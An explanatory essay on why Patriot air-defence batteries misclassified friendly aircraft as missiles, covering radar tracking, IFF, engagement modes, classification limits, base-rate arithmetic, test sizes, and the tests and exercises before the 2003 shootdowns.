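# Why air-defence systems kept mistaking aircraft for missiles after tests had shown the error

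## How does an air-defence system decide what a radar target is?

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies radar targets by type, and the type affects whether the system fires. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, says that a series of operational tests had shown this classification to be unreliable. Later software did not fully correct the fault, and operator training and units' written procedures did not cover it. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles, killing three airmen.

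### One track through a battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, up to eight launchers, a generator and a truck carrying radio antennas. Only the control station has people in it during a battle. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early manual for the system, the one radar does the work of nine radars in comparable older systems. It searches the sky, follows targets, queries them for their identity, and then follows and guides the battery's own interceptors. The crew turn the whole radar towards the expected direction of attack, and electronics steer the beam within that sector without rotating the antenna.

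When an aircraft enters the sector, the battery at first has only an echo. Further echoes allow the computer in the control station to open a track, a running record of one target's position, speed and heading, along with any labels the software or crew attach. A label can be no more reliable than the data in the track. Neighbouring batteries may be following the same aircraft from other angles, and their computers have to match the tracks so that one aircraft does not appear as two. This works only if each battery has entered its own position and orientation correctly, which is why the 1987 manual has pages on surveying instruments and alignment forms.

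Next, the software classifies the track, deciding what kind of object it represents, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whose object it is. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter on the equipment, lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar set, between detection and tracking. In practice all four overlap, because tracking supplies the evidence for both decisions, and both can change as more evidence comes in.

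The computer then ranks the targets by priority, using the places to be defended, which the battalion enters when it sets up the system. In one operating mode a person decides whether to fire, and in the other the software decides. If the decision is to fire, the computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, and an automatic countdown begins.

The radar detects the interceptor as it leaves the launcher and opens a two-way data link with it. In the original design, a computer on the ground steers the interceptor close to the target. A receiver in the interceptor then picks up radar energy reflected off the target and sends its measurements to the computer, which calculates the final corrections. The newer PAC-3 interceptor has its own radar seeker and destroys its target by colliding with it. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, an operator can still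 abort the missile in flight, but against a close target the flight lasts only seconds.

### What is it, and whose is it?

In Hawley's later account, the Patriot decision cycle begins with two questions, "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" Patriot handles them separately, although ordinary talk about "identifying" a target doesn't distinguish them. Most of the safeguards against shooting down friendly aircraft are part of answering the second question.

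The best known of these safeguards is IFF (identification friend or foe). A ground radar or an aircraft sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. The military version in use in 2003 was Mode 4, which Mode 5 has since replaced. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may have failed, been switched off by the crew, or held a different code from the unit querying it.

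IFF is one of several sources of identification. The battalion enters identification criteria when it initialises the system, and the crew can choose whether the software applies them automatically or leaves identification to the operators. Planners set aside corridors and altitudes for friendly flights. Air Force controllers and neighbouring units pass on what they know by data link and voice. Brigade and battalion officers have a radio circuit for identification, separate from the one their assistants use for engagements. The 1987 manual allows six results: four grades of friendly (friend, true friend, assumed friend and special friend), unknown and hostile.

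All of these checks are designed for aircraft. Nobody expects a ballistic missile to answer an IFF query, keep to a corridor or appear on a list of friendly flights, and if it comes from enemy territory towards one's own troops, there is little doubt whose it is. A wrong type label can therefore weaken the identification checks even when they all work as designed. If a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed and the software has labelled the track an aircraft, the missing reply leaves it unknown, which is a reason to look further. But if the software has labelled it a missile, the missing reply appears to confirm the label, because a missile would not be expected to reply.

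A correct transponder reply would show that a target is friendly and therefore not an enemy missile, since no enemy missile carries a friendly transponder. This helps only if the system or the crew looks for the reply and gives it more weight than the missile label. The danger arises when the system classifies an aircraft as a missile and the aircraft's reply is also missing. This is rare because two faults must coincide, but a crew that believes the target is an enemy missile doesn't expect a reply, so has no reason to suspect a fault when none comes.

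Army doctrine applied the same division to its rules for firing. In a passage on fast-moving ground offensives, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) makes preventing fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake) a primary concern. It calls for clearly defined and widely known rules of engagement for enemy aircraft, but describes the rules for enemy missiles as "less critical". Less emphasis on the missile rules is sensible in itself, because there are hardly any friendly missiles to protect, but it is safe only to the extent that the system can tell a missile from an aircraft.

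### Aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles

The Army groups aircraft with cruise missiles and drones as "air-breathing threats", because their engines take in air, and Patriot's designers had this group in mind. An aircraft usually leaves the most time for a decision. It is slow compared with other types of target, it may turn away, and somebody can perhaps reach its crew by radio.

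A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991, which burns its fuel early and then follows an arc to its target. A jet flying at about 250 metres per second takes about four minutes to cover 60 kilometres. A ballistic missile coming down at about 1,500 metres per second takes about 40 seconds. In that time the battery must detect the missile, build a track, classify it and fly an interceptor to meet it, which leaves the crew little time to think. The crew cannot wait for a clearer picture, because a warhead that gets through will land on a port, an airfield or a city.

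An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's emissions, so its target is the battery itself. Aircraft normally launch it, so it comes from airspace where friendly and hostile aircraft are flying. The early batteries carried decoy emitters to counter this threat, which under the 1987 manual the crew were to place 400 to 600 metres to one side of the radar. The crew could also shoot the missile down if they acted at once. In the first of the 2003 shootdowns, the system labelled a British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and according to Hawley's 2007 report, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

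The target types differ in how much time they allow and in who will suffer if the crew hesitate. A crew who doubt an aircraft label can often wait for another radar sweep or a call from battalion. If the label is a missile, they have only seconds to weigh their doubt against the risk of being killed or letting a warhead through.

### Who may fire, and in which mode

Patriot has two engagement modes, which use much of the same machinery. In semi-automatic mode, the system detects and processes targets but does not fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it selects and engages targets without waiting for authorisation. Operators watch and can override it, but if they do nothing, it fires.

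*Patriot*, a system history from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes engagements as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a human. That fits semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system also launches on its own, and the operator can only veto the launch.

When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised units not to use automatic mode, Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars*; the mode was there because engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. By 1997 the Army's manual instructed units on missile-defence duty to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because operators have very little time to make decisions once the system has classified a target as one.

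The same manual also tells batteries whose only task is missile defence not to engage aircraft unless higher authority directs it. A battery following both instructions would hold fire on a track labelled as an aircraft until ordered to shoot, but would fire on one labelled as a ballistic missile unless somebody stopped it.

Two crews, one at the battery and one at the battalion, normally handle a track before a launch. The battery's control station has a tactical control officer, who approves targets and checks the rules of engagement, a tactical control assistant, who carries out the launch commands, and a communications operator. The battalion has a similar van, the Information and Coordination Central, where a tactical director and an assistant oversee up to six batteries. The battalion sees more than any one battery because it combines their tracks and has links to higher headquarters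 and the Air Force.

Above the battalion, the air commander for the theatre, usually from the Air Force, decides how freely the batteries may shoot. Doctrine provides two methods of control, which are normally combined. Under positive control, a controller who can see the air picture directs fire by data link or voice. Under procedural control, batteries follow rules set beforehand. These rules set out reserved airspace, criteria for self-defence, and a "weapon control status" that may forbid firing except on orders or in self-defence, restrict it to targets positively identified as hostile, or allow it against anything not known to be friendly. Under the 1997 manual, tight central control is the expected arrangement whenever friendly aircraft dominate the sky. The manual also describes "management by exception", in which controllers step in to prevent forbidden engagements rather than direct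 every permitted one. This limits their workload, but it depends on them noticing a forbidden engagement in time.

Self-defence is the main exception to central control. A unit under attack may not have time to ask for permission, so the rules commonly let it protect itself. An air-defence battery's only evidence of an attack may be a label on a screen. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that the engagement of the Tornado was permissible self-defence against what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The crew could follow the rules and still fire on an aircraft by mistake, because their permission to fire depended on a classification that was wrong.

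Jamming, damage or a move by the battalion van can cut a battery off from the wider picture. Batteries can then exchange tracks directly with one another, according to the 1987 manual, but they lose the battalion's view and its links to higher command, and have to rely on procedures and their own screens. There may then be nobody outside the battery's own van to question a label.

### From the first Patriot to the numbered builds

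The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and added missile defence later, in stages. "PAC" stands for Patriot Advanced Capability. "PAC-3" can mean either a set of upgrades to the whole system or the new interceptor that came with the last of those upgrades. The dates below come mainly from the CSIS history. The contents of the PAC-3 stages come from *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, an entry in the 1998 annual report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to Congress on weapon tests.

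| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Original Patriot | First battalion forms in May 1982; fielding follows in January 1984 |
| 1988 | PAC-1 | New software gives a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles |
| 1990–91 | PAC-2 | New warhead and fuze for ballistic missiles; first combat use, against Iraqi Scuds |
| 1995 | PAC-3 Configuration 1 | Faster computer, data recorder and improved radar processing |
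| 1998 | PAC-3 Configuration 2 | Software to counter anti-radiation missiles; better communications |
| 2000–02 | PAC-3 Configuration 3 | Collision interceptor, further radar upgrades and PDB-5 software; ready for combat in August 2002 |
| From 2005 | PDB-6 | Software fixes after the 2003 shootdowns; unit training for its operational test begins |
| 2016 | PAC-3 MSE | Interceptor with nearly double the range enters service |

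PDB stands for Post-Deployment Build, a numbered software release for units that already have the system. Each PAC-3 configuration combined new hardware with one of these builds. Because software classifies targets, a battery's build number is often a better guide to how it sorts them than the type of missile on its launchers. PDB-7 and PDB-8 followed PDB-6, with intermediate releases such as PDB-6.5.

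Improvements to classification were planned well before 2003. Configurations 2 and 3 each included a package called Classification, Discrimination and Identification. In Configuration 2, it improved the connection to an intelligence broadcast so that outside information could help classify targets. In Configuration 3, it gave the radar high range resolution, which divides an echo into fine slices of distance and gives some indication of an object's length and shape. The developers completed the production test of that upgrade in May 1998, nearly five years before the Tornado was lost.

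## Why can an aircraft be classified as a missile, and how rare must the error be?

The fullest public description of how Patriot recognises a hostile missile is in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which examined the wreckage and took evidence from American and British witnesses after a Patriot battery destroyed the Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003. Patriot's computer compares each track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria, and labels the track a missile if it meets them.

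The actual limits are secret, but an invented rule can illustrate how such a classifier works. Suppose the software labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it is heading within 10 degrees of the radar, losing height, flying at between 200 and 1,200 metres per second, and not answering IFF. A missile on its way to the radar meets all four conditions, but so does a jet with a dead transponder flying at 230 metres per second as it descends towards an airfield just behind the battery. The software would mislabel the jet even if the radar measured it correctly and the computer applied the rule correctly, because both missiles and aircraft fly at speeds and headings within the limits.

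Such overlaps are common near a Patriot battery because batteries often defend airfields, where friendly aircraft come down to land all day. The Tornado met the actual criteria as it began its descent to base.

### Wide limits and tight ones

The RAF board called the criteria "very broad" and said they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The likely reason, according to McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), is that the Army stations Patriot units all over the world, and the system has to recognise missiles that fly in very different ways. Most anti-radiation missiles are fast, but the Israeli Harpy, a propeller-driven drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, cruises at about 50 metres per second. A speed range wide enough to include both would also include almost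 every aircraft.

Ballistic missiles vary too. The US Army's 1997 manual lists types with ranges from under 200 kilometres to several thousand, and longer-range missiles come down faster and from a greater height. Cruise missiles are the hardest to distinguish from aircraft by flight profile, because they also fly level under power. Defenders can also make the opposite error and mistake a cruise missile for an aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, Patriot units shot down none of the cruise missiles that Iraq fired in 2003, and such missiles are difficult to counter partly because they can be confused with aircraft. Other air-defence systems also confuse the two. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a friendly track that the Navy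 had falsely identified as an anti-ship cruise missile.

Tightening the limits means that fewer aircraft are mistaken for missiles but more missiles are missed. If the programmers of the invented rule raise its minimum speed from 200 to 400 metres per second, it will exclude every subsonic aircraft, but also any missile that has slowed below the new limit after its motor burned out. As long as the two groups overlap, no choice of limits will exclude all the aircraft and include all the missiles.

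The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This would avoid part of the trade-off, because the system doesn't need to recognise missiles that the enemy doesn't have. But it requires good intelligence and somebody in the theatre who understands which settings matter. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper written that September, describes soldiers' general knowledge of the data tables that Patriot loads at start-up, and of their effect on the air battle, as "minimal". Whether or not the missile criteria were in those tables, few crews would have been able to question them.

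Another way to make classification stricter is to require a track to fit the missile profile for longer before it is labelled a missile. Fewer aircraft will then be mislabelled, but crews will fire later at real missiles. The board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, had the crew held their fire.

### Tracks with nothing behind them

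A second kind of error is to show a missile where there is nothing in the air. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery in 2003, described both kinds in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an account of an investigation by the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Riggs said that some of the incoming ballistic missiles on the screens did not exist, while others were friendly American aircraft with the wrong label.

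The Army had encountered false tracks in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 false detections by Patriot, all in the first days of the air campaign. The back of the radar picked up many stray signals from airborne warning aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars, test equipment and communications systems, and flawed software turned some of this noise into targets. The batteries were firing automatically under computer control, and they launched 22 missiles at targets that did not exist, according to one report, or 24, according to an Army official. The Army fixed the fault by changing the software and fitting makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars, and units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

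On 18 January, two days before Iraq's first real ballistic missile attack in that theatre, Patriots reacted to false targets around Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. One battery got credit for the first successful interception of a Scud. A crew that fires at a false track can mistake the result for a successful defence, because in both cases the crew sees a target appear, launches, hears an explosion and may find no damage on the ground. Most reports did not identify that day's targets as false until after the war.

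A false track can also begin with a real aircraft. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT weapons analyst Theodore Postol explains how this could happen. A radar finds the distance to an object by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two Patriot radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft, a pulse from the second can reflect off the aircraft and reach the first slightly late. The first radar may then process it as an echo of its own pulse from something farther away. A radar pulse travels 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, and the radar halves that distance to account for the round trip. A delay of that length therefore produces a "ghost" about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, before any correction for the two radars' different distances from it. Because the beam points upwards, the ghost is also higher than the aircraft.

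Postol calculates that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. This would explain how an ordinary jet could produce a ballistic missile label. A jet in level flight looks nothing like a missile falling from far above it, so such a label near a jet suggests corrupted tracking data more than generous classification limits. Postol presents the idea as a guess, supported by diagrams and calculated trajectories but no recordings from the batteries.

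The Army's own history of the 2003 campaign, as reported by the Arms Control Association, says "cluttered cyberspace" confused radars and radios and may have contributed to the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in April. Hawley's 2007 report described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, but his later *Patriot Wars* attributed the engagement to a false ballistic missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. On the later account, the Patriot fired at a missile that didn't exist, and the interceptor found the aircraft while searching for its target.

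The two errors need different remedies. Tighter limits help little against a false track that falls inside them, and an IFF query doesn't help because there is no aircraft to answer it. Shielding and better signal processing remove some false tracks at the source. A radar at another angle can show that others are false, if the battery has a working link to it.

### Brittle rules

Engineers call software brittle when it handles the cases its designers anticipated but fails on others. Hawley, who takes the term from the human-factors researcher David Woods, faulted Patriot's developers for disregarding this weakness. He later attributed it to algorithms that work in black and white and have little capacity for grey. A simple rule with fixed limits gives the same label to a track that fits perfectly and one that barely qualifies.

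How much this matters depends on where the system operates. Safeguard, the source of Patriot's automatic mode, was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there is very little traffic. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere among friendly jets, drones and jamming, where Hawley considers classification and identification mistakes considerably more likely. A rule that was adequate at the edge of space could therefore fail in the lower atmosphere.

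Brittleness is a different problem from wide limits, although the same accident can involve both. The people who set a wide limit may know that some aircraft will fall within it and count on IFF to exclude them. They may not have provided for a friendly aircraft that is descending towards a battery with a dead transponder and a crew unaware of the fault. Each of these conditions is ordinary enough, but the rule fails when they occur together.

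Ordinary software checks compare the code with its specification, so they will miss this fault if the specification omits the dangerous case. McCarthy, following his thesis supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, distinguishes reliability from safety because software can do what its specification requires every time and still contribute to an accident.

Non-cooperative target recognition gives the classifier more evidence by identifying an object from its radar echo, without needing the object to reply. The high range resolution planned for Configuration 3 helps measure the object's length. A Tornado is about 17 metres long and many anti-radiation missiles are between four and five, so a radar that can measure the difference could tell them apart even when they are flying in exactly the same way. The spinning blades of a jet engine also leave a pattern in the echo that a rocket doesn't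 produce.

Both methods have limits. The engine blades are visible only from some directions, an object's length along the line of sight changes as it turns, and the computer needs reference data for each type of aircraft from many angles. An aircraft missing from that data can still be misclassified. Hawley lists target recognition and artificial intelligence among the technical remedies that developers kept pursuing while the equipment and crew together still classified targets too unreliably.

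### One false label in 10,000 sorties

Even if a classifier mistakes only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, whether a crew should believe its missile labels also depends on how many aircraft there are for each missile.

In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to one. Nobody has published the rate at which Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles, so the rates below are hypothetical.

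If the chance of a false missile label is *p* per sortie, *N* sorties produce *Np* false labels on average. If there are also *M* real missiles, all correctly labelled, the share of missile labels that are wrong is *Np* / (*Np* + *M*). With *N* = 41,000, *p* = 1/10,000 and *M* = 9, there are on average 4.1 false labels and nine correct ones, so about 31% of the missile labels are wrong.

| Hypothetical error rate per sortie | Expected false labels in 41,000 sorties | Share of missile labels that are wrong |
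|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

At about one error in 4,600 sorties, a missile label would be as likely to be wrong as right.

The same software's missile labels would be much more reliable in the war its designers had prepared for. In a massed attack with 500 ballistic missiles and only 5,000 friendly sorties, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce an average of half a false missile label alongside 500 true ones, so a crew could trust the screen almost completely. The Defense Science Board made a similar point without the arithmetic. It said that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

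The hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in about 20,500, and that counts only the errors that ended in a shootdown. A full count would add false labels that disappeared in time or that crews rejected. Hawley's count of engagements by US units also supports the rate, since two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

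Ten of those engagements followed a ballistic missile label, and one of the ten was an error. The only engagement that followed an anti-radiation missile label was the one against the Tornado. One case can't establish a rate, but a crew deciding whether to trust that label needed to know how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq was firing, and an overall figure for "missiles" would have misled them.

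Counting one chance of error per sortie also understates how rare the error must be. The Defense Science Board lists up to 62 American and allied batteries, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 54. If every battery had observed every sortie, there would have been between 2.2 and 2.5 million pairings of an aircraft with a battery. No battery observed them all, but a battery can observe the same aircraft many times in one flight, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. An error rate of one in a million *observations* could therefore still produce several false labels in a month. Any published error rate would need a stated unit, such as errors per sortie or per observation. In its announcement, the Army promises software that classifies objects better but gives no error rate.

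### What an IFF check is worth

A working transponder would remove most of these false labels. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification as a missile and the engagement. To see the size of the effect, take one in 10,000 as the rate at which an aircraft's flight profile alone matches a missile's, and suppose that Patriot withholds the label if the aircraft answers IFF. Suppose also that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, and that this has nothing to do with how they are flying. The combined rate is then

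1/10,000 × 5/100 = 1/200,000.

Over 41,000 sorties that gives about 0.2 false labels, and only 2% of missile labels would be wrong instead of 31%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If they tend to coincide, the right figure is the share of silent aircraft among those that look like missiles, which may be much higher than 5%. If it is 40%, the expected number of false labels rises to 1.6, and 15% of missile labels are wrong. IFF still helps in this example, but most of its benefit is lost, even though the transponders may work just as often across the whole fleet.

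Aircraft may be most likely to match a missile's flight profile in the same place where their transponder replies are most likely to go missing. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too many queries had jammed transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Queries pile up where many radars and aircraft are close together, such as near a defended airfield, where aircraft also descend towards the batteries.

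Several safeguards can depend on one piece of equipment. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to battalion because it was still waiting for its communications equipment. The RAF board thought the missing equipment might also have made it harder to obtain the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Without Mode 1, the battery had only Mode 4 to identify aircraft, McCarthy notes. On the Gettysburg in 2024, the shared data link was losing connection while several parts of the IFF display were failing, and the watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Multiplying the separate failure rates would have made either situation look far rarer than it was. That calculation assumes the failures are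 independent, and McCarthy criticises conventional risk assessment for making the same assumption.

A missing IFF reply is already one of the conditions for the anti-radiation missile label, so an operator learns nothing new by checking for one afterwards. The second check adds protection only if it uses different evidence, such as a radio call, a flight plan or another radar's track.

The 5% in the example may be optimistic. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix.

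### How large a test would have to be

To show with 95% confidence that false missile labels occur less than once in 10,000 trials, the Army would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* trials because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If one error occurred, the Army would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

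| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence | False labels that rate would give in 41,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 18,500 |
| 100 | 3% | about 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 4 |

Real flight tests are at the top of this table. Patriot engaged all five targets in the main operational test of the PDB-8 software, DOT&E reported. Earlier campaigns were of similar size. *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* records six flight tests between November 2005 and June 2006, four of them successful, and three more in the Limited User Test of PDB-6. The PDB-6.5 test included four flight tests instead of the seven originally planned, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*; the testers accepted the reduction because the software had changed less than they expected. For PDB-7, DOT&E describes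 three missile flight tests merged into one campaign, and it counted five Patriot flight tests in the 2013 fiscal year. These figures add up to fewer than thirty tests, and even thirty trials without an error would leave an error rate of nearly one in ten plausible.

Even that comparison overstates what the flight tests show about this error, because they mostly test whether Patriot can detect and destroy missiles. Hitting a target missile provides almost no evidence of how often Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for one. To measure that, testers have to present the system with many friendly aircraft, including some with failed transponders, and count how many it classifies as missiles.

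Hardware-in-the-loop simulators make large numbers of trials practical, because they can put hundreds of simulated aircraft through real Patriot equipment without anyone taking off. But if testers replay one scripted flight a thousand times and the software gives the same answer each time, they have tested only one case. The 3/*p* rule needs trials that vary as real flights do, and in the same proportions. A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include, so it is weakest at testing the unforeseen combinations of conditions that expose brittle rules.

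Everyday friendly traffic would be a better source of trials, because a battery can track aircraft without intending to fire and its crew can record every false missile label. The 41,000 sorties of 2003 exceeded the 30,000 trials in the example, so a complete record of how Patriot labelled them would have given a useful estimate of the error rate. Compiling it would have required batteries to pool their records, but according to the U.S. Army information paper, Patriot locations across the theatre did not share information about the anomalies they experienced.

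A small test can reveal a common error but cannot confirm that a rare one is rare enough. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test with 100 independent trials would have only a 1% chance of revealing the error. A single false label in such a test would therefore be strong evidence of a much higher rate under the test conditions, probably above one in 2,000. The operational tests that Hawley reviewed had shown misclassification repeatedly, and an error that recurs in tests of this size is very unlikely to have a rate of one in 10,000 under those conditions. Testers choose difficult conditions on purpose, so the rate in ordinary operations might be lower.

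## What had tests and exercises shown before 2003?

The most direct evidence that tests had revealed the error comes from Hawley, who had read old test reports and the classified inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns. He writes that operational tests had shown track misclassification, but gives no names, dates or numbers. Other accounts give dates and a few numbers, but most describe a different failure or leave it unclear which failure occurred.

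Press reports on Patriot tend to confuse misclassification with two other failures. In a failed identification, the system or its crew recognises an aircraft as an aircraft, but not as a friendly one. In a missed intercept, Patriot fires at a real target but doesn't destroy it, which is unrelated to how the software classified it. When a crew "shoots down" a friendly jet in an exercise, the cause may be misclassification or failed identification, and only a record of the label on the track can show which.

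Specialists also confuse the mislabelling of aircraft as missiles with failures of identification friend or foe (IFF). The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Patriot Performance in Iraq* presents "not exactly a surprise" as the Defense Science Board's verdict on the problem behind the 2003 shootdowns, but the board was describing the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF.

### Early doubts about automatic mode

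Hawley, a former air-defence officer who had just finished a doctorate in psychology, worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. The studies supported not making automatic mode the normal way of using the system, at least against aircraft, although some people in the Army wanted to. The software was too brittle, and automatic mode gave operators so few points at which they could influence an engagement that in practice they had to accept nearly all of the automation or none of it. In line with these findings, the Army's first guidance told units not to use automatic mode.

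Hawley's account is first-hand, but he published it more than 30 years after the studies. It describes a judgement about the software's limits and gives no count of mislabelled aircraft. Patriot could not engage ballistic missiles until 1988, so the studies probably did not measure how often it mistook aircraft for them.

### Mock battles and the Gulf War

Before Patriot, American fighters and ground-based missiles mostly kept to separate zones of airspace. Patriot's longer range meant that friendly fighters might constantly fly in and out of its zone, as Grosvenor, an Air Force major, explained in *Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)* (1991). In two exercises in the Air Force's Green Flag series, 88-3 and 89-4, simulated fratricide rose and ground-based air defences used more missiles when they shared airspace with friendly fighters. Grosvenor left out the figures to keep his monograph unclassified.

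UPI (2003) reported figures for the 1988 exercise, taken from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major. The exercise simulated a battle in which the enemy jammed IFF and radio. When fighters strayed out of their own zones into the missile zones, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%. UPI's numbers are third-hand, but Grosvenor's monograph, written 12 years earlier, supports the general finding.

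The drop from 50% to 6% suggests that failed identification caused most of the simulated losses. The batteries were shooting at aircraft they could not recognise as friendly, and neither Grosvenor nor UPI suggests that the screens displayed them as missiles. Green Flag therefore showed how much Patriot depended on IFF, but it isn't evidence of misclassification.

In the 1991 Gulf War, according to UPI, no Patriot fired on an allied aircraft. The batteries were under "weapons hold", the strictest control status. But Hawley mentions several reports of close calls with friendly aircraft when Patriots were in automatic mode, which he attributes to classification and identification problems. He calls these reports anecdotal and gives no details, but they are the earliest public hint of misclassification in the field.

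Weapons hold may have protected aircraft more than the software did in that war. But it didn't stop batteries from firing automatically at tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, as the launches at false targets showed. A friendly aircraft mislabelled as a missile would have had much less protection than one labelled as an unknown aircraft.

In 1992 Hawley was working on automation for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, the Texas base where the Army trained its Patriot crews. He concluded that the Army was heading for trouble by relying on automatic mode, and he warned both system developers and training developers. He also made the case in an unpublished paper on human operators and automation. He said he "got nowhere". His warning was based on general research into automation and his experience with air-defence systems. It shows that some developers had heard of the danger, but not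 that they had seen test data on mislabelled aircraft.

### What lay behind the 1996 findings

The Pentagon commissioned a joint test of the services' air defences in response to the crowded-airspace problem, and Grosvenor expected the test to end in the 1994 fiscal year. UPI describes an August 1993 test of Patriot and other systems in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, which may have been part of the joint test. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called the results "disturbing". It reported "unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide when fighters and surface-to-air missiles tried to intercept targets in the same airspace.

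*The Patriot Flawed?*, the web version of CBS News' *60 Minutes* investigation, quotes a second 1996 document, a Pentagon report that CBS doesn't name. The report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" for Patriot in the early 1990s. In CBS's paraphrase, Patriot often tried to shoot down friendly planes in tests. The quotation shows that the Pentagon knew of a serious problem seven years before the Tornado was lost, but not whether the planes' tracks were labelled as aircraft or missiles. The two documents may describe the same test, so they can't safely be counted as separate findings.

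Simulation specialists looked for a procedure that would protect friendly aircraft when IFF failed. According to UPI, a paper presented at a 1995 workshop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico compared how long aircraft stayed off the approved flight paths. Friendly aircraft strayed for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. If crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide would fall by 86% and no additional hostile aircraft would get through, because most of the friendly aircraft would be back on course by then and all the hostile ones would still be off it.

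The specialists treated fratricide as a problem of identifying aircraft, so this remedy would be useless once the software had labelled an aircraft as a missile. A ballistic missile may arrive in less than 60 seconds, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds.

### What the Army planned to measure in 1996

The U.S. Army Operational Test and Evaluation Command's *Test and Evaluation Plan* (1996) for Configuration 2 sets out what testers wanted to know about classification. The Configuration 2 software used flight profiles and other data to recognise anti-radiation missiles in flight and the aircraft that might carry them. The misclassification of the Tornado in 2003 presumably came from a later version of this function, so tests from before 1996 provide little evidence about that error.

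Under the plan, Patriot had to sort a set percentage of all detected objects correctly into ballistic missiles and everything else, and to recognise a set percentage of anti-radiation missiles. Both percentages are classified. The Army had therefore made accurate sorting a formal requirement by 1996, and its testers intended to compare the results with those of the older version of Patriot.

The requirement for anti-radiation missiles measured how many real ones the software recognised, but didn't limit how many aircraft it could misclassify as anti-radiation missiles. Software can score well on such a requirement by using wide limits, even if it then mistakes more aircraft for missiles. A broader measure of how well Patriot evaluated targets other than ballistic missiles might have revealed these errors.

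A separate criterion limited "erroneous engagements", but the planners postponed it to a later test, when the next software build and a further classification upgrade would be ready. The 1996 test could therefore succeed without showing whether the system would mistakenly fire on friendly aircraft.

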